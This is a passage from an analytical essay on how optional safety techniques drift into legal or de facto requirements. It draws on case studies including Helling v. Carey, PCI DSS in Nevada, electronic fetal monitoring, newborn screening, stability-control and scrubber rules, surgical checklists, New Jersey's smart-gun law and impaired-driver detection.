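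As a children's nurse, Koenig had seen a similar attachment to machines. Her intensive care unit acquired a machine for peritoneal dialysis, which cleans the blood of patients with failing kidneys by washing fluid through the abdomen. Nurses could do this by hand, simply and fairly safely. The machine suited adults better than small children, and one night its malfunctions nearly killed a three-year-old, but the doctors kept using it. She later chose to research a treatment that was not yet standard, because she thought people usually ask whether to use a machine too late, after everyone has accepted it.

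Koenig explains how doctors develop a sense of duty to use a treatment, but the study covers only plasma exchange, so it can't establish how often that sense is mistaken. Randomised trials in the 1980s supported plasma exchange for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, but a 1992 trial found no benefit in severe kidney disease caused by lupus. A doctor's sense of duty was therefore a poor guide to which patients the treatment would help.

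### Fear of liability

Courts can turn a rarely used precaution into one that professionals are afraid to omit. The standard example is Justice Hunter's opinion for the Washington Supreme Court in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling saw two eye doctors, first for nearsightedness and later for trouble with her contact lenses. They first measured her eye pressure in October 1968, when she was 32. She had glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve and usually has few early symptoms. She had already lost almost all her peripheral vision, and one of the doctors thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

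Medical experts on both sides agreed that the profession didn't require routine pressure tests for patients under 40. Glaucoma affected about one in 25,000 people under 40, compared with two or three in 100 people over 40. A jury found for the doctors, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment and held them negligent as a matter of law, which left only the damages to decide. Hunter quoted Learned Hand's tugboat opinion and reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and that the one patient in 25,000 deserved the same protection as people over 40.

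Hunter did not estimate what it would cost to test everyone. Suppose a missed case costs the doctor $1 million in damages. At one case in 25,000, this averages $40 a patient. Five tests over the years, at $5 each, cost the doctor $25, so the doctor saves money by testing if the tests catch every case. But if one test in twenty gives a false alarm, and each false alarm costs $200 to investigate, the five tests also cost patients and insurers an average of $50. That brings the total to $75 to avoid a loss of $40. The doctor will test anyway, because other people pay the $50 and patients are much less likely to sue over needless tests than over blindness. If enough doctors do the same, testing becomes customary, and even a court that defers to custom will require it.

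Justice Utter agreed with the result but thought it odd to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession normally prescribed. He considered the ruling close to strict liability, under which people pay for harm even if they were not at fault. The Washington legislature tried to restore the professional standard in 1975, but the court held four years later that the *Helling* rule had survived. Few courts elsewhere followed the rule.

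The medicine was also less certain than the court assumed. Many people with glaucoma have normal eye pressure when a doctor tests them, and many people with high pressure never develop the disease. Nearly fifty years later, the US Preventive Services Task Force concluded in *Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma* (2022) that the evidence was still insufficient to weigh the benefits and harms of screening adults. Helling's doctors may still have been wrong, because she had come to them repeatedly with eye trouble, so her case for a test was stronger than a healthy person's.

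### Insurers, buyers and standards bodies

Private contracts can require a technique even when no court or legislature does. In the early 2020s, many insurers began refusing to cover hacking losses at companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires users to give a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could still go without it, but would have to bear the whole loss from an attack.

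Payment cards show how such a condition can become law. The major card companies wrote a common security standard, PCI DSS, and made compliance a condition of accepting cards. In 2009 Nevada passed a statute requiring businesses that accept cards to comply with the "current version" of the standard, which has changed several times since. From March 2025 the standard required multi-factor authentication for all access to the systems that hold card data. Because the statute refers to the current version, that requirement became part of Nevada law without legislators voting on it.

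Relying on a standard can be sensible, because standards bodies usually know the field better than legislators and can react faster. But they may keep a requirement after the evidence no longer supports it. Security experts used to recommend changing passwords every few months. In 2017 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, advised against routinely requiring this, since people tend to respond with weak, predictable passwords. The payment card standard kept its 90-day rule for years afterwards, so many Nevada businesses were still legally required to follow it.

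### How a state-of-the-art clause tightens

A law can also refer to the best current methods without naming a standard. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. It mentions encryption as an example but doesn't specify how to store passwords. In 2018, hackers stole the data of about 330,000 users of Knuddels, a German chat site that had kept passwords in plain text. The regional data protection authority fined the company €20,000. Careful websites had long scrambled the passwords they stored, and the general clause made this a duty for Knuddels too.

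The duty to follow the state of the art becomes stricter as practice changes. A few firms adopt a new method, then a standards body or regulator describes it in guidance and others take it up. After the next accident, an inspector who has to decide what the state of the art was looks at the guidance and at what other firms were doing. A firm that has changed nothing can then be in breach, even though its safeguards were adequate when the law passed. AI developers' voluntary practices could become legal duties in the same way.

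How quickly an optional technology becomes compulsory depends on the wording of the law. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court compared three common phrases in 1978, when it ruled on the law governing a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. If a statute refers to "generally accepted rules of technology", a firm needs to do only what most practitioners already accept, so the law lags behind the best methods. "State of the art" requires the firm to keep up with the leaders. The nuclear statute used a stricter phrase, "state of science and technology". Under that standard, the authority must refuse a permit if the plant lacks a precaution that scientists consider necessary, even if nobody can build it yet.

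The Court accepted this open wording because legislators couldn't keep rewriting the statute as reactor technology developed. That is a good reason for a state-of-the-art clause, although it leaves firms less certain about what the law requires of them. In principle, the clause can also stop requiring a method that turns out not to work, but the first firm to abandon a method its competitors still use takes a legal risk.

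### Electronic fetal monitoring

Several of these mechanisms combined in the delivery room. An electronic fetal monitor continuously records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions, usually through sensors strapped to her abdomen. In the older method, a midwife or nurse listens to the heart at regular intervals, perhaps every 15 minutes and more often near the birth. Manufacturers began selling monitors in the late 1960s. Doctors hoped that continuous recording would reveal when a baby was short of oxygen, so that they could deliver it before it died or suffered brain damage. They especially hoped to prevent cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement that many of them blamed on oxygen shortage during birth.

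In an early trial, *The Evaluation of Continuous Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring in High-Risk Pregnancy*, Haverkamp and colleagues (1976) randomly assigned 483 women in Denver to a monitor or to a nurse who listened to the baby's heartbeat. The babies did no better with the monitor, but 16.5 percent of the monitored women had a caesarean section, compared with 6.8 percent of the others. American hospitals still increased their use of monitors, from about 45 percent of labours in 1980 to 85 percent in 2002, according to the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists.

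*Continuous Cardiotocography (CTG) as a Form of Electronic Fetal Monitoring* (Alfirevic, Devane and colleagues, 2017) combines 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. It was published by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. In the table, a relative risk of 1 would mean that monitoring made no difference, and a figure below 1 means the outcome was rarer with continuous monitoring than with listening at intervals.

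| Outcome | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Trials reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perinatal death (around the time of birth) | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.23 | 11 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84 to 3.63 | 2 |
| Neonatal seizures | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.80 | 9 |
| Caesarean section | 1.63 | 1.29 to 2.07 | 11 |

The monitor halved seizures, which are rare but frightening and sometimes signal brain damage. The trials showed no clear effect on deaths or cerebral palsy, the outcomes that had justified the monitor. They don't rule out a modest effect on deaths, since the confidence interval runs from a 41 percent reduction to a 23 percent increase. Caesareans rose by more than half. If 3 babies in 1,000 would otherwise have seizures and 100 women in 1,000 would have a caesarean, these ratios would mean 1.5 fewer babies with seizures and 63 more caesareans per 1,000 births.

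Hospitals have practical reasons to use the monitor that don't depend on these outcomes. One nurse can watch several traces on a screen, whereas listening at intervals takes close to one nurse per woman. If a family sues, the hospital has a complete record of the heartbeat, although the family's lawyers can use it too. Once a ward has planned its staffing around monitors, a woman who asks for a nurse to listen instead may find that none is free. The College accepts listening at intervals for low-risk births, but the staffing may leave her no alternative to the monitor, a situation similar to Illich's radical monopoly.

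The best defence of the monitor also concerns staffing. The trials compared it with careful listening by trained staff, and a ward that can't provide this may do better with a monitor than with a nurse who rarely comes. That would justify using monitors on short-staffed wards, but not treating them as the better method everywhere. British hospitals have the same machines, but British guidelines advise against continuous monitoring for healthy women at low risk.

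### Newborn screening

Fetal monitoring became routine without a statute, but in newborn screening, a new machine led states to quickly expand the list of tests required by law. American states have tested newborns since the 1960s, using a few drops of blood from the heel. They started with phenylketonuria, a disorder in which an ordinary diet damages the brain and a special diet prevents the damage. Most states don't ask for parents' consent, but they usually let parents refuse.

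For decades, laboratories generally needed a separate test for each disease. In the 1990s, tandem mass spectrometry made it possible to measure dozens of substances in one blood sample within a few minutes. The machine sorts molecules by mass, breaks them apart and sorts the fragments. Once a laboratory has bought one to test for a single disorder, testing for another adds almost nothing to the laboratory's costs.

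The American College of Medical Genetics proposed a national screening panel in 2006, at the request of a federal health agency. The college's experts scored 84 conditions, giving a condition points if the same test could also detect others. They recommended that every state screen for 29 core conditions and report 25 secondary ones, which laboratories would find while testing for the core conditions. Tandem mass spectrometry could detect 20 of the core conditions and 22 of the secondary ones. Doctors often had no proven treatment for the secondary conditions or knew little about how they developed.

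In *The Changing Moral Focus of Newborn Screening* (2008), the President's Council on Bioethics rejected the "technological imperative" as a reason to screen for whatever a machine can detect. The Council wanted states to require screening only for conditions that met the traditional criteria of Wilson and Jungner, which include an accepted treatment. It thought states could offer screening for other conditions as research, if parents agreed.

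The panel's defenders took a broader view of what counts as a benefit. Alexander and van Dyck (2006), in *A Vision of the Future of Newborn Screening*, had already argued against limiting screening to diseases with an effective treatment. Fleischman, Lin and Howse answered the Council in *A Commentary on the President's Council on Bioethics Report* (2009). Supporters of broad screening point out that an early diagnosis can spare a family years of searching for the cause of a child's illness and help the parents decide whether to have another baby. They also point out that it's hard to develop a treatment for a rare disease without finding patients early, and that under narrower screening, a laboratory that saw a worrying result for a secondary condition would have to hide it from the family.

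These are good arguments for offering the tests but weaker ones for requiring them, since parents who want the information could agree to receive it. The extra tests also burden families with false alarms. Suppose a condition affects one baby in 100,000 and the test gives a false alarm for two healthy babies in 10,000. Among 4 million births, roughly a year's total in the United States at the time, the test could find 40 affected babies, but it would also alarm about 800 families with healthy babies. Testing for more conditions would add more false alarms.

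The evidence differed widely between conditions on the same panel. The expansion had good support for MCAD deficiency. Babies with this disorder can die suddenly if they go too long without food, and parents can prevent this by feeding them regularly. Another core condition, 3-MCC deficiency, caused no illness in most of the babies whom screening identified. Some positive tests led doctors to healthy mothers who had unknowingly had the disorder all their lives.

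Having the machine did not make this choice necessary. Britain used the same technology to screen for MCAD deficiency but added conditions much more slowly. In 2015, England expanded its programme from two inherited metabolic disorders to six.

### How common is the drift?

People choose examples like these because the technique spread, so the examples can leave the impression that almost any technique eventually becomes compulsory. Suppose inventors produce a hundred safety techniques and ten become compulsory. If scholars write about eight of those ten and only five of the other ninety, their readers will find that 8 of 13 techniques, over 60 percent, became compulsory, although the true share is 10 percent.

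Nobody has a complete list of safety techniques, so the share that become compulsory is unknown. Winner complained that social scientists skewed their sample by studying fashionable new inventions and ignoring techniques that had been part of everyday life for decades. He was right about the neglect, but studying more established techniques would bias the sample further toward successes, because it would leave out the techniques that failed. Hofmann mentions that researchers spent millions of dollars looking for medical uses for magnetic resonance, electrical impedance and optical analysis of tissue. When he wrote, only magnetic resonance had succeeded, and it is the only one of the three that most patients have heard of.

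Some safety techniques have stayed optional for a long time even though they work. For example, the 2009 edition of the main American model code for houses required fire sprinklers in all new homes. Only California and Maryland then required them statewide, and many states barred their towns from doing so after builders objected to the cost. Pilots can still buy most light aircraft without a whole-plane parachute, although manufacturers have sold such parachutes for decades. Whole-body scans for healthy people, which clinics promoted heavily in the early 2000s, never became a standard part of medical care.

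Legislators have also dropped techniques they once required. In 1935, Connecticut became the first state to require couples to take a blood test for syphilis before marrying, and most other American states followed. The states repealed these laws as the tests found fewer cases. Illinois required a premarital HIV test in 1988. Turnock and Kelly (1989), in *Mandatory Premarital Testing for Human Immunodeficiency Virus*, reported that the first six months of testing found 8 infected people among 70,846 applicants, at an estimated cost of $312,000 for each person found. Marriage licences fell by 22.5 percent, and many couples went to neighbouring states to marry. The legislature repealed the requirement in 1989.

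Optional technologies often become compulsory, but this is not inevitable. The tendency is probably strongest where people reorganise their work around a technique, or where those who insist on it don't pay for it. Neither is true of home sprinklers. A house without them works like any other, and the builders who would have to install them are well organised.

### Whether the drift follows the evidence

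A technique can become compulsory because people keep learning that it works. Since 2011, federal health officials have recommended that hospitals test newborns for serious heart defects with a pulse oximeter, a small sensor that measures blood oxygen through the skin. Large studies had already shown that the test identified affected babies whom doctors would otherwise have sent home. States then began to require it. *Association of US State Implementation of Newborn Screening Policies for Critical Congenital Heart Disease With Early Infant Cardiac Deaths* (2017), by Abouk, Grosse and colleagues, compared states over time. It found that early deaths from these defects fell by about a third in states with a mandate in effect, relative to the others, and found no significant fall where the policy was voluntary. States were not assigned at random, so other differences could explain part of this,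 but supporters of a mandate need this kind of evidence.

The use of fetal monitoring nearly doubled after trials had begun to cast doubt on its main purpose. The important difference with newborn heart screening is that bad results might well have led people to use it less, because officials waited for large studies before recommending it.

When an optional technology becomes compulsory, it can also become harder to gather the evidence that would show whether this was a mistake. Once doctors consider a treatment standard, many feel that they can't ethically withhold it from half the patients in a trial. If the law requires the treatment, they may not be allowed to withhold it.

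Japan was able to reconsider a national screening programme partly because other countries had been slower to adopt one. In the mid-1980s it began to offer all infants a urine test for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. The test found many tumours, and most of the children survived. This looked like success, but some of these tumours disappear without treatment, so the high survival rate was weak evidence that the test saved lives. Researchers in Quebec and Germany compared screened children with children in places that did not screen. In 2002 both teams reported that screening had not reduced deaths from the disease, and Japan stopped its national programme the following year. A later Japanese analysis did find fewer deaths among screened children, so the question is not fully settled. If every country had started screening when Japan did, researchers would have had no unscreened children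 of the same generation for comparison.

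## What happened when regulators required a particular safety technique?

Japan offered its neuroblastoma test to all infants before anyone had shown that it saved lives. Regulators can make the same mistake when they require a technique, although some have waited for the evidence and succeeded. Five rules from the United States and Canada had very different results. One helped put a life-saving device into every new car, while another may have kept a product from being sold.

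### Stability control in cars

Electronic stability control (ESC) helps drivers whose cars begin to skid. A computer calculates how fast the car should be turning from its measured speed and sideways acceleration, then compares that with how fast it is actually turning. If the car is turning too fast, its rear is sliding out, so the computer briefly brakes the outer front wheel. If it is turning too slowly, the front is sliding, so the computer brakes the inner rear wheel. The driver only has to steer in the right direction.

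The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, required electronic stability control (ESC) in 2007. Carmakers had been selling it for over a decade, and researchers in the United States, Europe and Japan had studied its effect on crashes. NHTSA's statisticians looked at models that had gone from having no ESC to having it as standard. They compared crashes that ESC might prevent, such as running off the road, with crashes it couldn't affect, such as being hit while parked. If the old version of a model had 100 crashes of the first kind for every 100 of the second, and the new version had 66, ESC would seem to have prevented 34 percent of the first kind.

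That is the estimate for single-vehicle crashes of passenger cars in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), which announced the rule. For sport utility vehicles (SUVs), the estimate was 59 percent. The effect on all fatal crashes was smaller, since ESC can't help a driver who falls asleep. An NHTSA evaluation published the same year put that effect at 28 percent for light trucks, which include SUVs, and 14 percent for cars, though the figure for cars could have been due to chance.

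The first part of the rule defines the equipment, including the ability to brake each of the four wheels separately. The second part is a driving test in which a machine swerves the car at 50 miles an hour and then straightens the steering wheel. One second later, the car must be rotating at no more than 35 percent of its peak rate, and after 1.75 seconds at no more than 20 percent. The car must also have moved far enough sideways, because otherwise a car that barely responded to steering would pass.

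NHTSA didn't rely on a test alone because it thought manufacturers could pass almost any single test without fitting ESC, and because nobody had a practical, repeatable test for skids in which the front slides. It decided that waiting several years for such a test, or leaving those skids out of the rule, would lead to more deaths, so it named the equipment in the rule instead. This is a good argument for premise 6, that no milder rule would do as well. NHTSA did leave out roll stability control, a newer system, because there was too little evidence on whether it worked.

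Manufacturers had put electronic stability control (ESC) in about 29 percent of 2006 models and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011 without a mandate. NHTSA expected ESC to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. It attributed only 1,547 to 2,534 of these, a little over a quarter, to the rule because many vehicles would have had ESC anyway. It estimated that the rule would cost about $985 million a year, or an average of $58 per vehicle.

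Ten years later, NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) put the number of lives saved over those five years at 7,024, of which 1,949 were in 2015. Nobody can count people who didn't die, so the agency calculated the number from those who did. If ESC prevents a share *E* of deaths, the *F* deaths that still occur in cars with ESC are the remaining share, 1 − *E*, and the number of lives saved is

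*F* × *E* / (1 − *E*).

In 2015, 1,411 people died in the relevant crashes of passenger cars with standard ESC. NHTSA took *E* to be 37.8 percent, which gives about 857 lives saved. The result depends heavily on *E*. The agency's earlier estimate for cars, 55 percent, would have given about 1,725, twice as many. For light trucks, the agency raised its estimate from 50 to 55.9 percent.

The 7,024 lives include those of people whose cars would have had ESC without the rule, so we can't credit all of them to the mandate. The mandate's share is uncertain, because Congress had ordered NHTSA in 2005 to write a rule against rollovers, and some of the manufacturers' "voluntary" plans may have anticipated it. But we don't need a precise figure to justify the rule. NHTSA expected it to cost at most $330,000 for each life saved, counting injuries as fractions of a life and discounting later benefits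 at 3 percent a year. Even if the rule did only a third as much good as NHTSA expected, it would have cost about $1 million per life, much less than American regulators were willing to spend.

### Scrubbers on coal plants

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide, a gas that damages lungs and causes acid rain, from a power plant's exhaust, usually by spraying the exhaust with a mixture of water and limestone. Engineers in the 1970s knew that scrubbers worked, but also that a plant could emit less sulphur dioxide by burning lower-sulphur coal, often at a lower cost.

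The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set emission limits that new plants could meet by using the best system of reducing emissions. According to a teaching case from MIT, the agency had to find, taking cost into account, that the system was "adequately demonstrated". The EPA limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat, which they could meet with either scrubbers or cleaner coal.

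Congress amended the Act in 1977, and the rule that followed added a second condition. New plants also had to remove 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide that their coal would otherwise have produced, or 70 percent if they emitted less than 0.6 pounds per million Btu. In practice this required a scrubber, although it looks like a performance standard. A plant burning dirty coal that would produce 10 pounds could comply by using a scrubber to remove 90 percent. A plant without a scrubber, burning clean coal that produces 1 pound, would emit the same amount but break the law because it hadn't removed any sulphur dioxide.

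The politics help to explain why. The economist David Popp (2001) writes in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* that the requirement was meant to protect the jobs of miners in states with high-sulphur coal. The economist Robert Crandall said the coalition behind the clean-air laws of the 1970s consisted of declining industries, high-sulphur coal producers and environmentalists. The best-known critique is *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, first published in 1981, by the lawyers Ackerman and Hassler (2008), who in the subtitle call the Act a "multibillion-dollar bail-out" for high-sulphur coal producers.

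Ackerman and Hassler argued that Congress should have told the EPA what to achieve and let it choose how. The focus on scrubbers led the agency to neglect simpler methods such as washing coal before burning it, which could remove 20 to 40 percent of the sulphur at much lower cost. Some of their figures come from the stricter rule that the EPA proposed in 1978, so those figures make the final rule look worse than it was. Environmentalists also had a respectable reason to want scrubbers everywhere, because scrubbers would further reduce emissions from Western plants that already burned low-sulphur coal.

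The critics also pointed out that the rule covered only new plants. According to Reason's *Political Pollution*, they argued that utilities would run old, dirty plants for longer to avoid the cost of building new ones, and that sulphur dioxide would increase in some of the most polluted parts of the country. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, studied 44 utilities and found that regulation did slow the replacement of old plants, as the critics predicted. But the age of the plants had no clear effect on emissions, and regulation on the whole reduced them.

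In 1990 Congress repealed the 90 percent requirement and set up a market in permits instead. From 1995, the dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. They could buy and sell permits, and could cut emissions however they liked. In the first year, scrubbers accounted for about 45 percent of the reductions, and switching fuels, mainly to cleaner coal, accounted for the rest.

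The change from one system to the other let Popp examine what each had done to innovation. People often say that mandates stop it, but inventors took out more patents on removing sulphur dioxide before 1990 than after. To find out what these inventions were good for, Popp estimated how much useful knowledge was available when each of 180 scrubbers started work. He gave a patent that was *s* years old the weight

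e^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − e^(−0.25(*s* + 1))).

The first factor shrinks as an invention goes out of date, and the second grows as news of it spreads. A patent therefore counts most about four years after the patent office grants it. Popp then tested whether scrubbers built when more knowledge was available removed more sulphur dioxide or cost less to run, controlling for the regulations on each plant and the price of low-sulphur coal.

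The average patent from before 1990 cut a scrubber's running costs by about $4,000 a year, out of roughly $3 million, but had almost no effect on how much sulphur dioxide it removed. Patents from the 1990s cut running costs and also increased removal, with a year's worth of patents raising the share removed by about 1.6 percentage points. Only 17 percent of the scrubbers installed under the 1977 amendments removed more than 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide, compared with 85 percent of those under the 1990 Act. Popp published the study in a journal in 2003 with the same conclusion.

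If a plant's coal would produce 50,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, a scrubber that removes 95 percent instead of 90 prevents another 2,500 tons of emissions. That reduction was worth nothing to the owner under the old rule, but it is worth $250,000 a year with permits at $100 a ton, roughly their price in the early years of the market. A better scrubber could even have been a disadvantage under the old rule if the EPA had responded by requiring everyone to match it. Popp mentions this possibility but doesn't test it.

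The study isn't conclusive. Only 26 of the scrubbers came under the 1990 Act, and their owners had chosen to install them, probably at plants where a very good scrubber was worth the money. The Act also gave extra permits to plants that removed at least 90 percent. But these objections apply more to the 1990s than to the earlier period, when the law required a scrubber and inventors mostly made scrubbers cheaper. The lower cost was a benefit, but it didn't make the air cleaner.

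### Surgical checklists

In 2008 the World Health Organization published a 19-item checklist for surgical teams. Teams go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, ask about allergies and antibiotics, and count the needles and sponges at the end.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 percent to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate fell from 11 percent to 7 percent. These effects are very large, but the study had no comparison group, so other improvements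 at the hospitals may have contributed, and staff may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

Many health authorities took up the surgical safety checklist within a year or two. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. The rule only required disclosure, but it concerned a single named technique, and hospitals soon reported using it in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71 percent to 0.65 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The complication rate hardly changed, going from 3.86 percent to 3.82 percent.

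The surgeon Lucian Leape replied, in an editorial published with the study, that the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because teams hadn't really used it. He argued that ticking the boxes doesn't prevent complications unless people also do what the boxes describe. There is good evidence that teams can tick the boxes without doing the checks. In *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations on children at an American hospital. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the checklist every time, but they had carried out an average of only 4 of the 13 checks due before the first cut.

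Leape's reply is fair as a point about whether checklists work, although a supporter could use it to explain away almost any bad result. It matters much less to the question of whether to require them, because a legislature can only get the kind of use that a rule produces. If a checklist prevents 30 percent of deaths when the team takes it seriously, and a rule leads to serious use in one operation out of five, deaths would fall by 6 percent. The Ontario study's confidence interval, which runs from about 20 percent fewer deaths to 3 percent more, includes a reduction of that size but excludes anything like the halving in the eight hospitals.

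Later results from elsewhere are more encouraging. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist at two Norwegian hospitals, one surgical speciality at a time in random order. The complication rate fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland by Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, looked at about 6.8 million admissions for surgery from 2000 to 2014. Deaths had been falling very slowly until Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010, and then fell much faster. The checklist's introduction was associated with a 37 percent reduction in deaths. Patients who didn't have surgery saw no such improvement.

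Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme that also included training, regular measurement and other changes to surgical care. The Scottish data therefore can't show how much of the improvement was due to the checklist, but they do suggest that it can work across a whole country when hospitals get help with it. There is similar evidence from South Carolina, where fourteen hospitals that volunteered for a checklist programme and completed it had fewer deaths after surgery three years later, while the state's other hospitals didn't improve. But hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably better run than most, so a legal requirement might not produce the same improvement in the others.

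### New Jersey's smart-gun law

A "smart" or personalised gun fires only for its authorised user. It may recognise a fingerprint, for example, or a radio signal from the user's ring or watch. Such a gun might prevent a child from shooting someone with a parent's pistol, or a thief from using a stolen one. It wouldn't prevent owners from shooting themselves, and most gun deaths in the United States are suicides.

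In December 2002, when nobody was selling personalised handguns, New Jersey passed a law to make them compulsory once they were available. Within about three years of a manufacturer delivering a production model to a dealer anywhere in the country, New Jersey's dealers would have to stop selling almost all other handguns. The police were exempt. The law set nearly the lowest possible standard for availability, since one model in one shop was enough, whatever its price and however well it worked.

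People who opposed the mandate could therefore stop it by keeping the first gun out of the shops. In 2014 a German company, Armatix, tried to sell its iP1 pistol in the United States. A gun shop in California displayed the pistol, then denied any connection with it after gun owners reacted angrily. In Maryland, Andy Raymond said that his shop would sell it, but dropped the plan within a day or so after callers threatened to kill him. Opponents feared that, because of the New Jersey law, a sale in Maryland would take away the choice of buyers in New Jersey.

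New Jersey's attorney general concluded later that year that the iP1 would not have triggered the mandate. The pistol didn't meet the legal definition because anyone could fire it while it was within about ten inches of the owner's watch. It was also a small-calibre gun that cost about $1,800 with the watch, and in 2017 a hacker showed he could defeat its lock with $15 worth of magnets.

It is hard to say how much harm the law did, because smart guns had other problems and the hostility to them was older than the law. Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson in 2000 after it made an agreement with the federal government that included developing smart guns. Still, even the law's main sponsor, State Senator Loretta Weinberg, came to think the law was getting in the way of the technology. She offered to support its repeal if the National Rifle Association stopped obstructing smart guns.

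New Jersey replaced the law in July 2019. Under the new one, a state commission decides which personalised guns are good enough. Once it has approved a model, every dealer must offer at least one approved gun for sale, but dealers can still sell ordinary guns. Four years later, the company Biofire started taking orders for a pistol that unlocks by fingerprint or face. This is weak evidence that the mandate had held the technology back, because Biofire had been working on the gun since before the repeal.

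### Detecting impaired drivers

The federal infrastructure law of November 2021 goes further than New Jersey's because it applies whether or not anyone sells the technique. It directed NHTSA to require new passenger vehicles to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The system may monitor how the person drives, measure blood alcohol, or do both, but it must work "passively", meaning the driver doesn't have to do anything. This rules out the ignition locks that courts order for drunk drivers, which require the driver to blow into a tube before the car will start.

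More than 10,000 people a year were dying in American crashes that involved a drunk driver, and Congress cited an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the technology could prevent over 9,400 deaths a year. That estimate assumes every car has a working system, and doesn't show that one can be built. A research programme that the government and the car industry began in 2008 was developing sensors for the driver's breath and fingertip, but no carmaker had them in ordinary production. Cameras that monitor drivers for drowsiness were already on sale, but telling a drunk driver from a tired one is harder.

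False alarms are a particular problem because nearly all drivers are sober. Suppose Americans make 500 million car trips a day and the system wrongly stops one sober driver in a thousand. About 500,000 people a day would be unable to drive to work or to a hospital. Even one false alarm in 100,000 trips would stop 5,000 people a day. Engineers can reduce the number by making the system less sensitive, but then it misses more drunk drivers.

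The law gave NHTSA until November 2024 to issue the rule. In January 2024 the agency took a preliminary step, publishing an advance notice to ask what technology existed and how to test it. At the start of 2026 it had still not proposed a rule. The law allows it up to three more years if it can't yet write a standard that is practicable and objective. Opponents, who call the technology a "kill switch", have tried to cut off funding for the work, but the House of Representatives voted down their attempts in 2023 and January 2026.

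The mandate has not yet put a detector in any car, but it could still be useful if it makes companies develop one. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90 percent within a few years, though no manufacturer knew how. They missed the original deadlines, but most American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Those carmakers had a measurable target, though, while suppliers of alcohol sensors don't yet know what error rate NHTSA will accept or when anyone will have to buy their product.

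### Comparing the cases

| Rule | Prior evidence | Checking real use | Room for better methods | Incentive to develop the technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | Crash studies from several countries | Easy: inspect and test the car | Some, within the definition | Makers already had a market |
| Scrubbers | Good on removal, poor on whether every new plant needed one | Fairly easy: measure the exhaust | Little until 1990 | Strong, but for lower costs |
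| Surgical checklists | Promising, without a comparison group | Hard: someone has to watch | Hospitals could adapt the list | Unclear |
| Smart guns | None from ordinary use | Easy in a shop | Any personalised gun, but no other safeguard | Probably negative |
| Impaired-driver detection | Estimates of potential benefit | Unknown until there is a test | Any passive system | Positive in principle, weak without a standard |

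Prior evidence was most useful when it came from the conditions that the rule would create. ESC works without the driver's help, so drivers who had it before 2007 used it in much the same way as drivers did afterwards. This made the early crash studies a good guide, even though NHTSA later had to revise the figures. The eight hospitals in the checklist study were a worse guide to Ontario, because they had chosen to take part and had researchers to help them. Better evidence from similar hospitals wouldn't have solved this problem.

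This is also why it matters whether a regulator can verify real use. An inspector who finds ESC in a car can be fairly sure that it will work on the road. NHTSA allowed manufacturers to fit an off switch, but the system generally has to come back on each time the driver starts the car. With a checklist, a completed form is easy to record but is a poor measure of whether staff did the checks that save lives. A rule can make it a worse measure by giving staff a reason to fill in the form whether or not they have done the checks.

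It's harder to say how much freedom a rule should leave. Complete freedom would have made the ESC rule unenforceable, at least until someone invented a better test. But even careful regulators can exclude good methods by accident. NHTSA's first draft referred to applying the brakes at each wheel, which would have left out electric cars that slow a wheel with its motor. After public comment, the agency changed the wording to cover any braking force. The scrubber rule had a worse fault because it excluded a well-known method, burning cleaner coal, and Congress took more than a decade to change it.

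A mandate's effect on incentives depends on who gains from the next improvement. Under the scrubber rule, a utility gained from a cheaper device but not from a more effective one. In New Jersey, the first company to sell a smart gun would have angered people who did not want to buy one, and its competitors would have shared the market that the mandate created. A promise to require a technique once it exists can therefore discourage people from producing it, especially if opponents can block the first sale. The impaired-driving law does not have this problem, because no one can stop the mandate by refusing to sell a sensor.

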